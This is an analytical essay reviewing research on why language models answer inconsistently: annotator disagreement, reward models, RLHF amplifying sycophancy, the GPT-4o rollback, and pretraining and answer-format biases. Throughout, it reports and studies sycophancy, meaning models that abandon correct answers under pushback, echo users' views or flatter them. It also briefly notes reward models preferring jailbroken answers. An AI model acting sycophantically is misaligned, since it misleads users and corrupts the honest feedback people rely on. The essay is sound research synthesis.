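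Experts can disagree as much as ordinary annotators. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists score 360 chatbot replies to invented mental health messages on eight five-point scales. Although the psychiatrists had first practised together for 90 minutes, differences between the replies accounted for only 9% to 30% of the variation in scores, depending on the scale. The rest came from the psychiatrists and from measurement error. They disagreed more about replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts than about replies on attention deficit disorder.

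The differences tended to run in one direction, with one psychiatrist, A, scoring higher than another, C, in 52% of comparisons and lower in 15%. In interviews, A described checking first whether a reply could hurt someone, C stressed the user's culture, and the third psychiatrist, B, cared most about whether the reply would lead a person to seek help. Jafari and colleagues conclude that an average of their scores reflects nobody's clinical judgment. But part of the gap exists because C is a stricter marker, and converting each psychiatrist's scores into comparisons between replies would remove that part. Each psychiatrist also scored each reply only once, so the study can't show how consistent their individual judgments were.

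In *Hidden Consensus*, a study in Malaysia, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) let 20 annotators accept more than one answer to a prompt. The 107 prompts covered subjects such as religion and language, and three people marked each prompt's three answers as acceptable or not. For 79% of prompts, at least two answers each won a majority. For 41%, two or more answers tied as the most accepted, so choosing one winner would require an arbitrary tie-break. The paper gives the example of the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

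Those percentages are better evidence that near-ties are common than that groups of people disagree. The annotators accepted 65% of all answers. If each had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more majority-backed answers and about 46% would have had no single winner. The annotators' written reasons suggest that they were not choosing at random, but the counts alone do not show that they held different views, because we would expect similar counts from generous annotators.

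Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, found that the mix of annotators affects the finished model. They collected ratings of about 1,800 chatbot answers on gender-related topics from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, then used DPO to tune seven models on different groups' ratings. Models tuned on women's ratings produced slightly less toxic text than models tuned on men's. Models tuned on liberals' ratings scored about 5 percentage points higher for emotional awareness than those tuned on conservatives', and there was a similar gap between models tuned on White and Black annotators' ratings. But people within each group also disagreed a lot, so a separate model for each group would still combine conflicting views.

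How developers handle disagreement had a larger effect. The models' toxicity score fell by 0.242 when Ali and colleagues kept every rating, by 0.229 when they averaged the ratings for each answer, by 0.158 when they took the majority's rating, and by 0.039 when they used only the answers on which all annotators agreed. They infer that disagreement contains useful information, but averaging, which also erases the disagreement, worked about as well as keeping every rating. Averaging may do better than majority voting because it lets a strong minority view affect the result: ratings of 1, 1 and 5 become 1 by majority vote but 2 as a rounded average. Using only unanimous answers worked badly at least partly because annotators disagreed on about 85% of answers, which left few to train on. An AI model measured the toxicity, and Ali and colleagues did not test whether any of the tuned models answered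 reworded questions more consistently.

### Cycles in models' own choices

If conflicting values survive training, they might show up as cycles in a model's choices. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, looked for such cycles in seven models with public weights. They repeatedly asked the models to choose between every pair within sets of 50 jokes, 50 cities, 50 isotopes and 50 people in the path of a runaway car. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

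Chance alone can produce such patterns, so Chawla and colleagues tested for more than chance. If a model gave each item one score and added independent random noise, then whenever it favoured X over Y and Y over Z, it would favour X over Z at least as strongly as the stronger of those two preferences. The models broke this rule more often than noise could explain, even when the prompt wording and option order stayed fixed. A statistical model that switches between up to five rankings often predicted the models' choices better than one with a single ranking.

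Human answers to the car dilemmas also split into several rankings. One, which accounted for 59% of comparisons, favors children and pregnant women. Another, at 26%, favors doctors and executives over them. Google's Gemma 4 31B followed a single ranking close to the more common human one. Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model can learn several rankings from the many people who wrote its training text and from its annotators.

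The factual questions suggest that disagreement among annotators is not the main cause. Four of the seven models also seemed to switch between rankings when they compared cities by population, which does not involve values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third of the 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one, which looks like patchy knowledge. Chawla and colleagues did not trace any of the rankings to preference data. A reward model with a single score would not rule out such cycles, because each pair of items is a separate prompt and the reward model only has to rank the answers to one prompt at a time.

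### Reward models that keep the disagreement

A distributional reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. In the simplest version, by Siththaranjan and colleagues, each answer has a mean score μ and a spread σ, and

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. Suppose A's mean is 1 point above B's. If both spreads are 0.5, the model predicts that 92% of people prefer A. If both are 2, it predicts 64%. A large spread therefore marks an answer that people judge very differently.

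On Anthropic's data, this model detected the mixture of instructions without being told which half each comparison came from. The answers themselves accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when it was trained on the helpfulness half and 77% on the harmlessness half, but only 53% when it was trained on both. A developer can also be cautious and score each answer near the bottom of its range. In a version that predicts a full distribution over a set of possible scores, this reduced the preference for jailbroken answers from 32.1% to 13.4% without making the model worse at judging helpfulness. The figure for the standard pooled model was 25.1%. These results are for reward models, and an assistant tuned with them might behave differently.

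Zhang and colleagues had more modest success on everyday disagreement. On MultiPref, their version predicted annotators' choices with about 66% accuracy, the same as a standard reward model. It scored 0.62 at separating pairs that divided annotators from pairs they agreed on, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The standard model scored 0.46. On HelpSteer2, the best distributional model scored 0.65 but was slightly less accurate at predicting choices.

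Predicting a mean and a spread does not solve the problem of cycles, because the model still always predicts that a majority will prefer the answer with the higher mean. Nash learning from human feedback, a method from Google DeepMind, avoids this by dropping scores. A network predicts what share of people would prefer one answer to another, and the assistant learns to do as well as possible against its strongest opponent. For the three annotators with circular rankings, the ideal solution is to give each answer a third of the time. This treats the annotators equally, but the assistant would appear highly unstable in a test that repeated the same prompt.

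Group-wise reward models keep a separate score for each group of people or each set of instructions. In the example with two groups, one score would rank A first and the other would rank it last, so the developer would have to choose openly between A, which most people prefer, and B, which nobody ranks last. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained two reward models on separate halves of Anthropic's data, and each did better at its own task than a model trained on both halves together. This approach only works if someone has recorded which group or instruction each judgment came from.

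Personalised training goes further and adapts answers to the individual. In *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained single models to follow either of two opposite preferences, such as taking or avoiding risks. Each training dilemma had answers for both preferences, and the prompt stated which one to follow. After ordinary training on only one preference, a small Qwen model chose a matching option 85% of the time for that preference and 35% for the other. After the researchers' paired training on both, the figures were 88% and 82%. Ordinary training on both gave 85% and 74%, so much of the gain came from showing the model both sides.

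Such a model is designed to give different answers to people with different values. A test that changes a user's stated beliefs and checks whether the answer stays the same would count this as instability, which would be correct if the question had a factual answer.

### Errors and different readings of "helpful"

Some disagreements that look like conflicts of values are probably errors. Zhang and colleagues found that mistakes or invented facts in the answers were a cause of disagreement in 14% of their MultiPref sample and 24% of their HelpSteer2 sample. Some annotators may have missed them. Other disagreements come from ambiguous requests. When a user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one answer described the database software and another acted it out. Annotators who prefer different answers may share the same values and disagree only about what the user meant.

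The psychiatrists' widest disagreement, over how clearly a reply set out the limits of an AI, also came from reading a criterion differently. Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, and explained in an interview that a reply could earn a high mark only if it explicitly reminded users they were talking to an AI, not a professional. Psychiatrist A was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 replies that A gave a 4.

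Jafari and colleagues doubt that more discussion would fix this, because the psychiatrists had already practised together, their interviews showed that they held different principles rather than being confused, and no test could prove one of them right. The practice session is the weakest of these reasons, because it evidently didn't reveal that the psychiatrists disagreed about something as basic as what the scale measured. A clearer instruction, such as to give high marks only to replies that mention being an AI, would probably have brought A's and C's scores much closer together.

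It would not have settled whether chatbots should include that reminder. Someone has to choose the rule, and annotators who follow it will produce consistent data even if many of them think it is wrong. That consistency may be enough to make a model stable, since a model can apply a standard steadily whether or not people agree with it.

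## The view that shared human biases are magnified by training

A model that applies one standard consistently is stable only if the standard does not depend on who is asking. Suppose annotators all slightly prefer answers that agree with the user. Their judgments would be consistent, and a reward model could learn the preference accurately. But an assistant tuned with that reward model might tell a supporter of rent control that the policy works and an opponent that it doesn't.

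Not every shared taste makes a model unstable. If annotators favour long answers, the assistant will write long answers for everyone, which may be tiresome but is stable. Biases towards length and formatting matter here mainly because they show how reward models pick up shared tastes. Sycophancy is more directly linked to instability, because the reward for an answer then depends on the user's opinion.

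### Do annotators reward agreement?

Ajeya Cotra suggested in 2021 that training on human approval would produce models that seek approval in unwanted ways. Perez and colleagues raised the same concern in 2022, after finding that when users described themselves, models echoed their views. Most of the early evidence about the cause of this behavior comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023).

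"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" begins by showing that five assistants of the time, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, were sycophantic in ordinary tasks. The assistants praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it and less if the user claimed to dislike it. When users replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" to correct answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake 98% of the time. When users tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Meta's Llama 2.

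Sharma and colleagues then looked for a cause in the helpfulness half of Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. They used a regression to estimate how much each feature affected the chance that annotators chose an answer, with the other features held equal. Together the features predicted 71.3% of choices correctly on new pairs, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. But each feature had a small effect, at most about 6 percentage points, and truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

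In another test, a user stated one of 266 common misconceptions, and annotators chose between an answer that explained the error and a persuasive answer that agreed with it. They tended to prefer the truthful answer, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. They could not look anything up, so some may have chosen the agreeing answer because they believed it rather than because they found it pleasing.

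The reward model that Anthropic used for Claude 2 scored the agreeable answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. This may be due as much to detail as to agreement, because the bare corrections gave no explanation. Corrections with an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeable answer, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time.

### Length, lists and jargon in reward models

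Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested whether reward models exaggerate what annotators like. They studied five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to each so that it exaggerated the feature. The model then rewrote the exaggerated answer into a plain one, so that both versions had been rewritten. Three people judged each pair, as did four reward models trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference data.

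The reward models favoured the exaggerated version in more than 60% of cases overall, with rates of 89.5% for lists and 60.1% for length. They contradicted the human majority in 39.4% of cases, which is high given that two judges choosing at random would disagree half the time. The reward models and the majority disagreed in more than half of cases on jargon and vagueness.

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of the reward models' biases in 2,500 comparisons from the training data. When only one of two answers had a given feature, annotators had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time if the feature was a list and 54.4% of the time if it was jargon. On the rewritten pairs, the average correlation between a feature and the reward models' choices was +0.36, compared with −0.12 for people, so training had apparently turned a slight preference in the data into a strong one.

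Part of this exaggeration comes from counting how often an answer wins without measuring by how much. A 54.4% preference for jargon corresponds to a score gap of only 0.18, but a reward model that had learned exactly this gap would score the answer with jargon higher every time two answers differed in nothing else. With a gap this small, RLHF with a heavy penalty on drift would barely change the language model. Jargon in real answers may also come with expertise, so the annotators who chose those answers did not necessarily like the jargon.

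The results for sycophancy give less support to the view that training magnifies shared biases. The reward models chose the flattering version about as often as people did, though often for different questions, and they disagreed with the human majority in about 41% of pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues also used three commercial chat models as judges. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the flattering version roughly 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. A developer who replaces annotators with AI judges like these could make an assistant more sycophantic than the annotators would have.

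### How tuning magnifies a small preference

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what happens when an assistant is tuned against a reward model that favours agreement. They write the ideal solution as a reweighting of the starting model's answers by their reward r:

new probability = starting probability × e^(βr) / Z

Z is the average of e^(βr) over the starting model's answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Shapira and colleagues' β is 1 divided by the β in the formula score − β × drift, so it grows with optimisation pressure.

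For example, suppose a model initially picks answer X 70% of the time and Y 30% of the time, whoever is asking. The reward model rates X and Y equally, except that it adds 0.5 for agreeing with the user. If β is 2, agreement multiplies an answer's odds by e^(2 × 0.5), or about 2.72. For a user who favours X, the odds of X rise from 2.33 to 6.34, which makes X 86% likely. For a user who favours Y, the odds of X fall to 0.86, which makes X 46% likely. After training, the model therefore agrees with either user more often than not.

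A bonus of 0.5 means that 62% of annotators would prefer the agreeing answer if the two were otherwise equal. The largest effects that Sharma and colleagues found were closer to 56%, which corresponds to a bonus of 0.24. With β still at 2, X would be 79% likely for one user and 59% for the other. β would have to be just over 4 for this weaker bias to produce the split of 86% and 46%.

Real answers also differ in accuracy, detail and tone, so the reward for agreement is rarely a fixed bonus. Shapira and colleagues therefore derive a general condition. Take a prompt in which the user holds a false belief, and let A be 1 for answers that endorse the belief and 0 for answers that correct it. Then

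change in the rate of agreement = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z

The covariance is calculated over the starting model's answers. Z is always positive, so tuning increases agreement exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average e^(βr) than correcting answers.

The size of the change also depends on how evenly the starting model's answers are split. If p is the share of answers that agree, the covariance equals p(1 − p) times the reward gap, which is the difference between the two averages. This factor is 0.25 when the model is evenly split and about 0.01 when it agrees only 1% of the time. A model that is nearly certain of the facts should therefore change little unless the reward gap or the pressure is very large.

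Under weak pressure, tuning makes the model more agreeable when agreeing answers have the higher average reward. Stronger pressure can reverse this, because a few very high scores can dominate the average of e^(βr). Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 90% of correcting answers score 0 and the other 10% score 3. Correcting answers average only 0.3, so weak pressure makes the model more agreeable. At β = 2, however, the average of e^(βr) is about 7 for agreeing answers and 41 for correcting ones, so tuning makes the model less agreeable.

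### From annotators' choices to the reward

To connect the reward to annotators, Shapira and colleagues define a "mixed-pair bias statistic". A mixed pair is one agreeing and one correcting answer to the same prompt. If P is the share of annotators who prefer the agreeing answer, the statistic for a prompt x is

B(x) = average of ln(P / (1 − P)) over mixed pairs

If the annotators' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, B equals the average reward of agreeing answers minus the average reward of correcting ones. A positive B therefore means that weak tuning will make the assistant more sycophantic on that prompt. If the choices do not fit the model, for instance because majority preferences form a cycle, B has to exceed a margin that grows with the misfit for the same conclusion to follow.

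Agreeing answers can win most comparisons even when B is negative. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers each beat corrections 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of all comparisons, but B is about −0.09 because the formula gives lopsided defeats a lot of weight.

B measures a preference for the user's side and is calculated separately for each prompt, so it can be positive for opposite opinions on the same topic. Annotators might favour "yes" when a user thinks rent control works and "no" when a user thinks it fails. A dataset with equal numbers of each kind of user would look balanced to a developer who checks only whether it leans left or right, but a reward model trained on it would still learn to reward agreement with the user.

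### Testing the theory on reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions from Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy tests. In some prompts the user suggested a wrong answer, and in others challenged a correct one. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers when told to agree with the user and 64 when told to correct the user. Three public reward models then scored the answers. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average.

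Answers that corrected the user therefore scored higher on most prompts, and tuning against these reward models should usually reduce sycophancy. The figure is also approximate. The two sets of instructions may have produced answers in different styles, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length. At least one prompt, which asked for the model's favourite colour and suggested blue, had no wrong answer to agree with. All three reward models were small, with at most about 7 billion parameters.

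A second test used best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. This favors high-scoring answers without changing the model that writes them. With N = 16, an answer at the 99th percentile of the scores is about 14 times as likely to be the output as it is in a single draw, and a median answer is about 2,000 times less likely. As N increased, sycophancy rose on prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the other prompts.

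The same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the answers, so the method partly guaranteed this result. But Shapira and colleagues had sorted the prompts using a different model's answers, which suggests that a reward model's bias on a given prompt carries over from one assistant's answers to another's. They also found that the RLHF version of one model was more sycophantic than the version trained only on example answers.

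Sharma and colleagues' earlier results were more mixed. Using Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers made an assistant less likely to adopt a wrong answer the user had suggested or to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model repeated such mistakes more often and gave more feedback slanted to please the user. It was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning began.

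The theorems assume unlimited preference data, a reward model that can give any answer any score, and tuning that reaches the ideal solution. Real tuning stops earlier, and real reward models apply what they learn from some prompts to others, sometimes wrongly. The theory therefore predicts the direction of a change better than its size. It also takes the starting model as given, so it cannot explain sycophancy that existed before preference tuning. Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty on agreement that would cancel the amplification, but they have not tested it.

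### Why annotators might lean the same way

An annotator may choose an answer that supports the user's belief because it seems kinder, or because the annotator shares the user's misconception. Shared misconceptions would normally lead to a stable error, because a reward model trained on the preferences of people who believe a myth would favour the myth no matter who asked. But these misconceptions can lead to sycophancy when users judge the answers to their own questions, because each user then rewards their own opinion. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this kind of feedback produces more sycophantic models than feedback from independent annotators.

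Working conditions could also bias many annotators in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that annotators under sustained stress, for example from reading about violence and self-harm, may prefer answers that offer immediate emotional validation. Suppose annotators make 20% of their judgments under this stress, and it raises their chance of preferring the validating answer from 50% to 65%. Overall, they then prefer that answer 53% of the time, which adds a gap of about 0.12 between the two answers' scores.

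Hiring more annotators under the same conditions would not even make the estimate of this gap much more precise, because annotators who share a workplace may make correlated judgments. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's illustration, 1,000 annotators working in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide only as much information as about 48 independent annotators.

All these numbers are hypothetical. The evidence that such work causes strain comes mainly from content moderation, and nobody has shown that it changes preference data. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose checking whether preferences drift during a working session, and whether models are unusually validating when users are distressed but not when they ask neutral questions. Even if they are right, this bias would better explain why a model is too soothing in a crisis than why it gives opposite answers to two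 people with different opinions.

### The GPT-4o rollback

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It began a full rollback on April 28 because the updated model was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also ended up "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions".

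One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People who press these buttons are judging answers to their own questions, the situation that worries Shapira and colleagues. OpenAI wrote that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the problem. In an earlier statement, quoted by Willison in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

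Besides using thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, OpenAI's update changed how the model used memory and recent information, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI believed that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". So reward signals do not all push towards agreement, and the result depends on how a developer weights them. OpenAI called this an early assessment and gave no measurements, so readers cannot tell how much the thumbs data contributed.

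OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model liked it. The company had no specific test for sycophancy, and it released the model despite some expert testers feeling that something was slightly off. The user trial was poorly suited to catching the problem because it measured approval, which a sycophantic model is good at winning. OpenAI did not report whether the model gave contradictory answers to users with opposite views, so the episode is better evidence that tuning can increase sycophancy than that it made the model's answers unstable.

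### Measurements from 2026

Researchers need versions of a model from before and after preference tuning to find out whether the tuning causes sycophancy. Few developers release both, so the newest measurements come from small open models. Yang and colleagues ran three kinds of test on three such models at every stage of training. The table shows the rate of sycophancy before and after preference tuning.

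| Test | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer when the user objects | 53.4% → 48.0% | 60.5% → 63.8% | 50.9% → 45.1% |
| Sides with the user's stated opinion | 91.8% → 91.8% | 79.6% → 81.8% | 84.8% → 92.0% |
| Validates the user or avoids challenging them | 76.6% → 74.2% | 83.9% → 87.9% | 74.5% → 73.7% |

Preference tuning increased sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Most of the sycophancy was present before preference tuning. OLMo 3's largest late increase in sycophancy on opinions, 11.7 points, came after preference tuning, during reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

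Percentage points can understate a change when the rate is already high. Tülu 3's rise from 84.8% to 92.0% on opinions doubled its odds of siding with the user, a fairly large effect in Shapira and colleagues' terms. Yang and colleagues also found signs of the bias in the preference data. In each of the three models, they identified a pattern of internal activity associated with agreeing with the user, and the chosen answers activated it more than the rejected ones. But the example answers used in the previous stage activated it about as strongly, on average, as the preference data did, and there were 7 to 43 times as many of them.

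Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, report a much larger effect on OLMo 3. They asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions and challenged each correct answer with messages such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". OLMo 3 switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% of the time after it. In Yang and colleagues' test of the same model, with maths and medical questions, the rate rose only from 60.5% to 63.8%. The users in that test escalated to detailed arguments and citations, and the model may have given way so often before DPO that the rate had less room to rise.

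OLMo 3's preference data did not come from annotators. For about half the pairs, its developers took every chosen answer from a large Qwen model and every rejected answer from a tiny one, assuming the large model writes better. The large model was also 22.5 times as likely as the tiny one to give in when challenged. When Blank and colleagues trained a model on this half alone, the rate at which it gave in reached 35%. When they swapped the chosen and rejected answers, the rate fell to 0.6%.

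Almost none of the pairs showed a user correcting the assistant, and Blank and colleagues found no open sycophancy in those that did. DPO seems to have passed on a tendency of the large model through answers about other topics. This is strong evidence that preference tuning can magnify sycophancy, but the bias came from the choice of AI models and not directly from human preferences.

Both groups found that Tülu 3 gave in to objections slightly less often after DPO. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found the same, and that the older OLMo 2 gave in more often after each training stage. They tested 13 versions of five models, including base models. When a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their answers. Every tuned version gave in more often than its base model, and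 most sometimes gave in even on the questions where they had been most confident. When the user proposed a different answer, the tuned models abandoned 61% to 100% of their correct answers.

The habit was already present after training on example answers, before any preference tuning. Human preferences could still have contributed indirectly. Yang and colleagues point out that much of the example text used to train their three models came from commercial assistants, which had been tuned on preferences. A model that imitates those assistants may copy their sycophancy.

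## The view that pretraining and question format cause most of the instability

Yang and colleagues' measurements of sycophancy suggest that a model could develop most of its instability before it is trained on any preference data. On this view, the base model largely determines which irrelevant details change the finished assistant's answers, and flaws in annotators' judgments make only a small difference at the end of training. The view also holds that much of the instability researchers measure appears only when a question restricts the answer to a form such as yes or no.

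### Swapping the tuning data

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) tested whether a model's biases come mainly from pretraining or from tuning data. The study used cross-tuning, in which two base models swap tuning datasets. If tuning data were the main cause, two base models tuned on the same data should end up with similar biases. If pretraining were the main cause, a base model should keep much the same biases whatever the tuning data.

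Itzhak and colleagues used two older open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. OLMo's developers had tuned it on Tulu-2, a set of conversations between users and assistants, and T5's developers had used Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks. The researchers tuned each model on both datasets, three times per dataset with different random seeds, and tested the resulting 12 models for 32 cognitive biases.

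Many of these tests also measure stability. In the anchoring test, one prompt asks the model how much to allocate to some purpose, and a second version first asks whether it intends to allocate more than 74%. The extra number should not affect the answer. The bias score is the average difference between the answers to the two versions, scaled to run from −1 to 1, where zero means no effect.

Models with the same base had more similar sets of scores than models with the same tuning data. Itzhak and colleagues measured this with the silhouette score, which compares each model's distance from its own group with its distance from the other group. It also runs from −1 to 1. Grouping by base model scored 0.104, grouping by tuning data 0.028, and random grouping 0.014. A clustering algorithm that split the models into two groups, without using information about how they were made, scored no higher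 than grouping by base model. The pattern also held for versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned on shared datasets.

A silhouette score of 0.104 is still low, so the groups overlap heavily. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of those differences from the effect of the training text. Tuning clearly mattered too. In one test of whether a model judges arguments by how believable their conclusions are, OLMo's score rose from 0 to 0.53 after its original tuning and T5's from 0.03 to 0.39. Itzhak and colleagues suggest that pretraining leaves a hidden tendency that tuning brings out, but they only inferred this tendency from the tuned models.

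More importantly for the debate about annotators, both datasets consisted of example answers, not preference comparisons. The experiment shows that the base model affected these biases more than the example answers did, but it did not test whether preference data could override the base model.

Chance in training was another cause. A random seed determines the order of the training examples and the starting values of any newly added weights. Some biases barely changed between seeds, but others scored near zero in one run and much higher in another. Chance can therefore leave a model with a consistent bias that its data doesn't explain. Scores averaged over the three seeds correlated only moderately with those of the developers' own tuned models, at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. Part of that mismatch is probably because Itzhak and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights and used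 only 350,000 of Flan's 15 million examples.

### The same preference data on different base models

Reward models allow a more direct test because researchers can train them on identical preference data and change only the base model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading public reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Each model scored every word in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

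Reward models built on Llama ranked words about achievement, such as "success", higher than models built on Gemma did, and ranked words about relationships lower. One developer trained a Llama-based model and a Gemma-based model on the same preference data. The Llama-based model gave its top scores to versions of "Freedom" and the Gemma-based model to versions of "Love". The word probabilities of the base models showed the same difference. When Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on identical data, the difference appeared again and persisted.

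*RewardBench 2* (2025), a test suite for reward models, reports that reward models slightly favoured text written by their own base model, regardless of their preference data. The data also mattered, since reward models trained on preference data from the Tülu project favoured answers from Tülu models more than other reward models did.

These results are evidence against the idea that a reward model records only what annotators wanted. They are weaker evidence about stability, because a reward model that always prefers "Freedom" to "Love" is stable. Training on example answers, which comes before preference tuning, may also matter more than either pretraining or preference data. *Value Drifts* (2025) reports that this stage generally establishes a model's values and that preference tuning rarely changes them.

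### Separating the word, the position and the verdict

Claude Sonnet 4.5's habit of answering "no" to both "approve" and "oppose" could come from the word "no" itself, from its usual position as the second option, or from its meaning as a rejection of whatever the question proposes. Huang varied these features separately in 1.35 million trials on ten models in 23 configurations, each a model with a particular reasoning setting.

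Half of the yes/no prompts listed "no" first. The gap p − q, which is the usual measure of yes–no bias, can then be split in two:

pull of the word = (gap with "yes" first + gap with "no" first) / 2

pull of the position = (gap with "yes" first − gap with "no" first) / 2

For Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, the gap was −0.91 when "yes" came first and, calculated from the published components, −0.49 when "no" came first. The effect of the word was −0.70, towards "no", and the effect of position was −0.21, towards whichever option came last.

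In these prompts, answering "no" still always means rejecting the proposal. To separate the two, Huang replaced the words with letters, as in "A" for yes and "B" for no, and swapped the letters' meanings in half of the prompts. A model biased towards rejection should still reject more often than it accepts. But Sonnet 4.5's preference for one verdict over the other was +0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. On the 11 dilemmas with complete results, it chose the letter B about 70% of the time.

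GPT-5.6-Luna, a newer OpenAI model, showed the opposite pattern when it ran without reasoning. Its gap on the usual yes/no test was only −0.08, so it would have passed. With letters, its preference for the affirmative verdict was +0.42, the largest in the study, which means it affirmed the proposal about 71% of the time. A coherent model would have done so half the time, because the approve and oppose questions were balanced. The preference also appeared when Huang used numbers or symbols instead of letters.

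It is unclear whether Luna has a general tendency to say yes. In the yes/no test, a preference for the affirmative verdict should also have produced a preference for the word "yes", but the preference for the word was about zero. Either a bias against the word cancelled the preference for the affirmative verdict, or the letters and symbols helped to produce that preference. The result also depended on how Huang reversed the question. The preference was +0.42 when Huang changed "approve" to "oppose", but +0.13, with a margin of error that includes zero, when Huang rewrote the whole question to ask about the opposite course of action.

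The large number of trials also makes the estimates look more precise than they are, because each rests on at most 18 dilemmas. The general finding is still robust, since 20 of the 23 configurations showed at least one effect of answer format after correction for multiple comparisons.

Tastes that most annotators share do not easily explain the direction of these effects. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some current models lean strongly towards "yes" and others strongly towards "no". A common human bias would probably push them the same way, unless companies' data or training methods differ enough to reverse it. People answering surveys also tend to agree with statements, while Sonnet 4.5 does the opposite, although annotators who judge a model's answers are doing a different task.

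### Why close calls are more sensitive

Huang uses a simple formula to explain why format matters most when a model is nearly undecided. Let θ be the model's stance on a course of action, from −1 to 1, as measured by numerical ratings. Then

P(model chooses the course) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ ± m)/s))

Here m is the strength of the format's effect on the answer, which is added in one version of the question and subtracted in the other. The number s measures how gradually the model shifts between answers as its stance changes.

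Suppose m is 0.3 and s is 0.2. If the model is undecided, with θ at 0, it chooses the course 82% of the time in one version and 18% in the other. If θ is 0.8, it chooses the course over 99% of the time in the first version and 92% in the second. The format has an equally strong effect in both cases, but the model with θ at 0.8 would look much more stable.

A low bias score can therefore mean either that the question format has little effect on a model or that the test contained few dilemmas on which the model was nearly undecided. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was nearly undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas, and the wording still had little effect on its answers. Gemini 3 Flash was nearly undecided on only three, so its low average may understate how much wording can affect it. Alignment training could likewise make a model look more stable by making it more decided, without making it less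 susceptible to the format.

### Steadier answers from scales and free text

The same models gave much steadier answers when they did not have to say yes or no. Huang had them rate each course of action in 24 ways, varying the scale, the wording and which end of the scale meant "acceptable". On a scale from −1 to 1, the spread of a model's stance across these forms was 0.10 to 0.21, depending on the configuration. A spread is not the same measure as Sonnet 4.5's gap of 0.91 between two wordings, but even half that gap, the distance of each wording from their average, is more than twice the largest spread.

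Huang also let the models say in their own words what they would do, and had AI judges from two model families record which course of action the model chose in each reply. Both judges found a clear choice in 97.5% of about 23,000 replies, and they never recorded opposite choices. In the median configuration, the stances from free text correlated at 0.87 with those from the ratings. The free-text stances agreed equally well with the yes/no answers once Huang averaged over the different wordings and orders.

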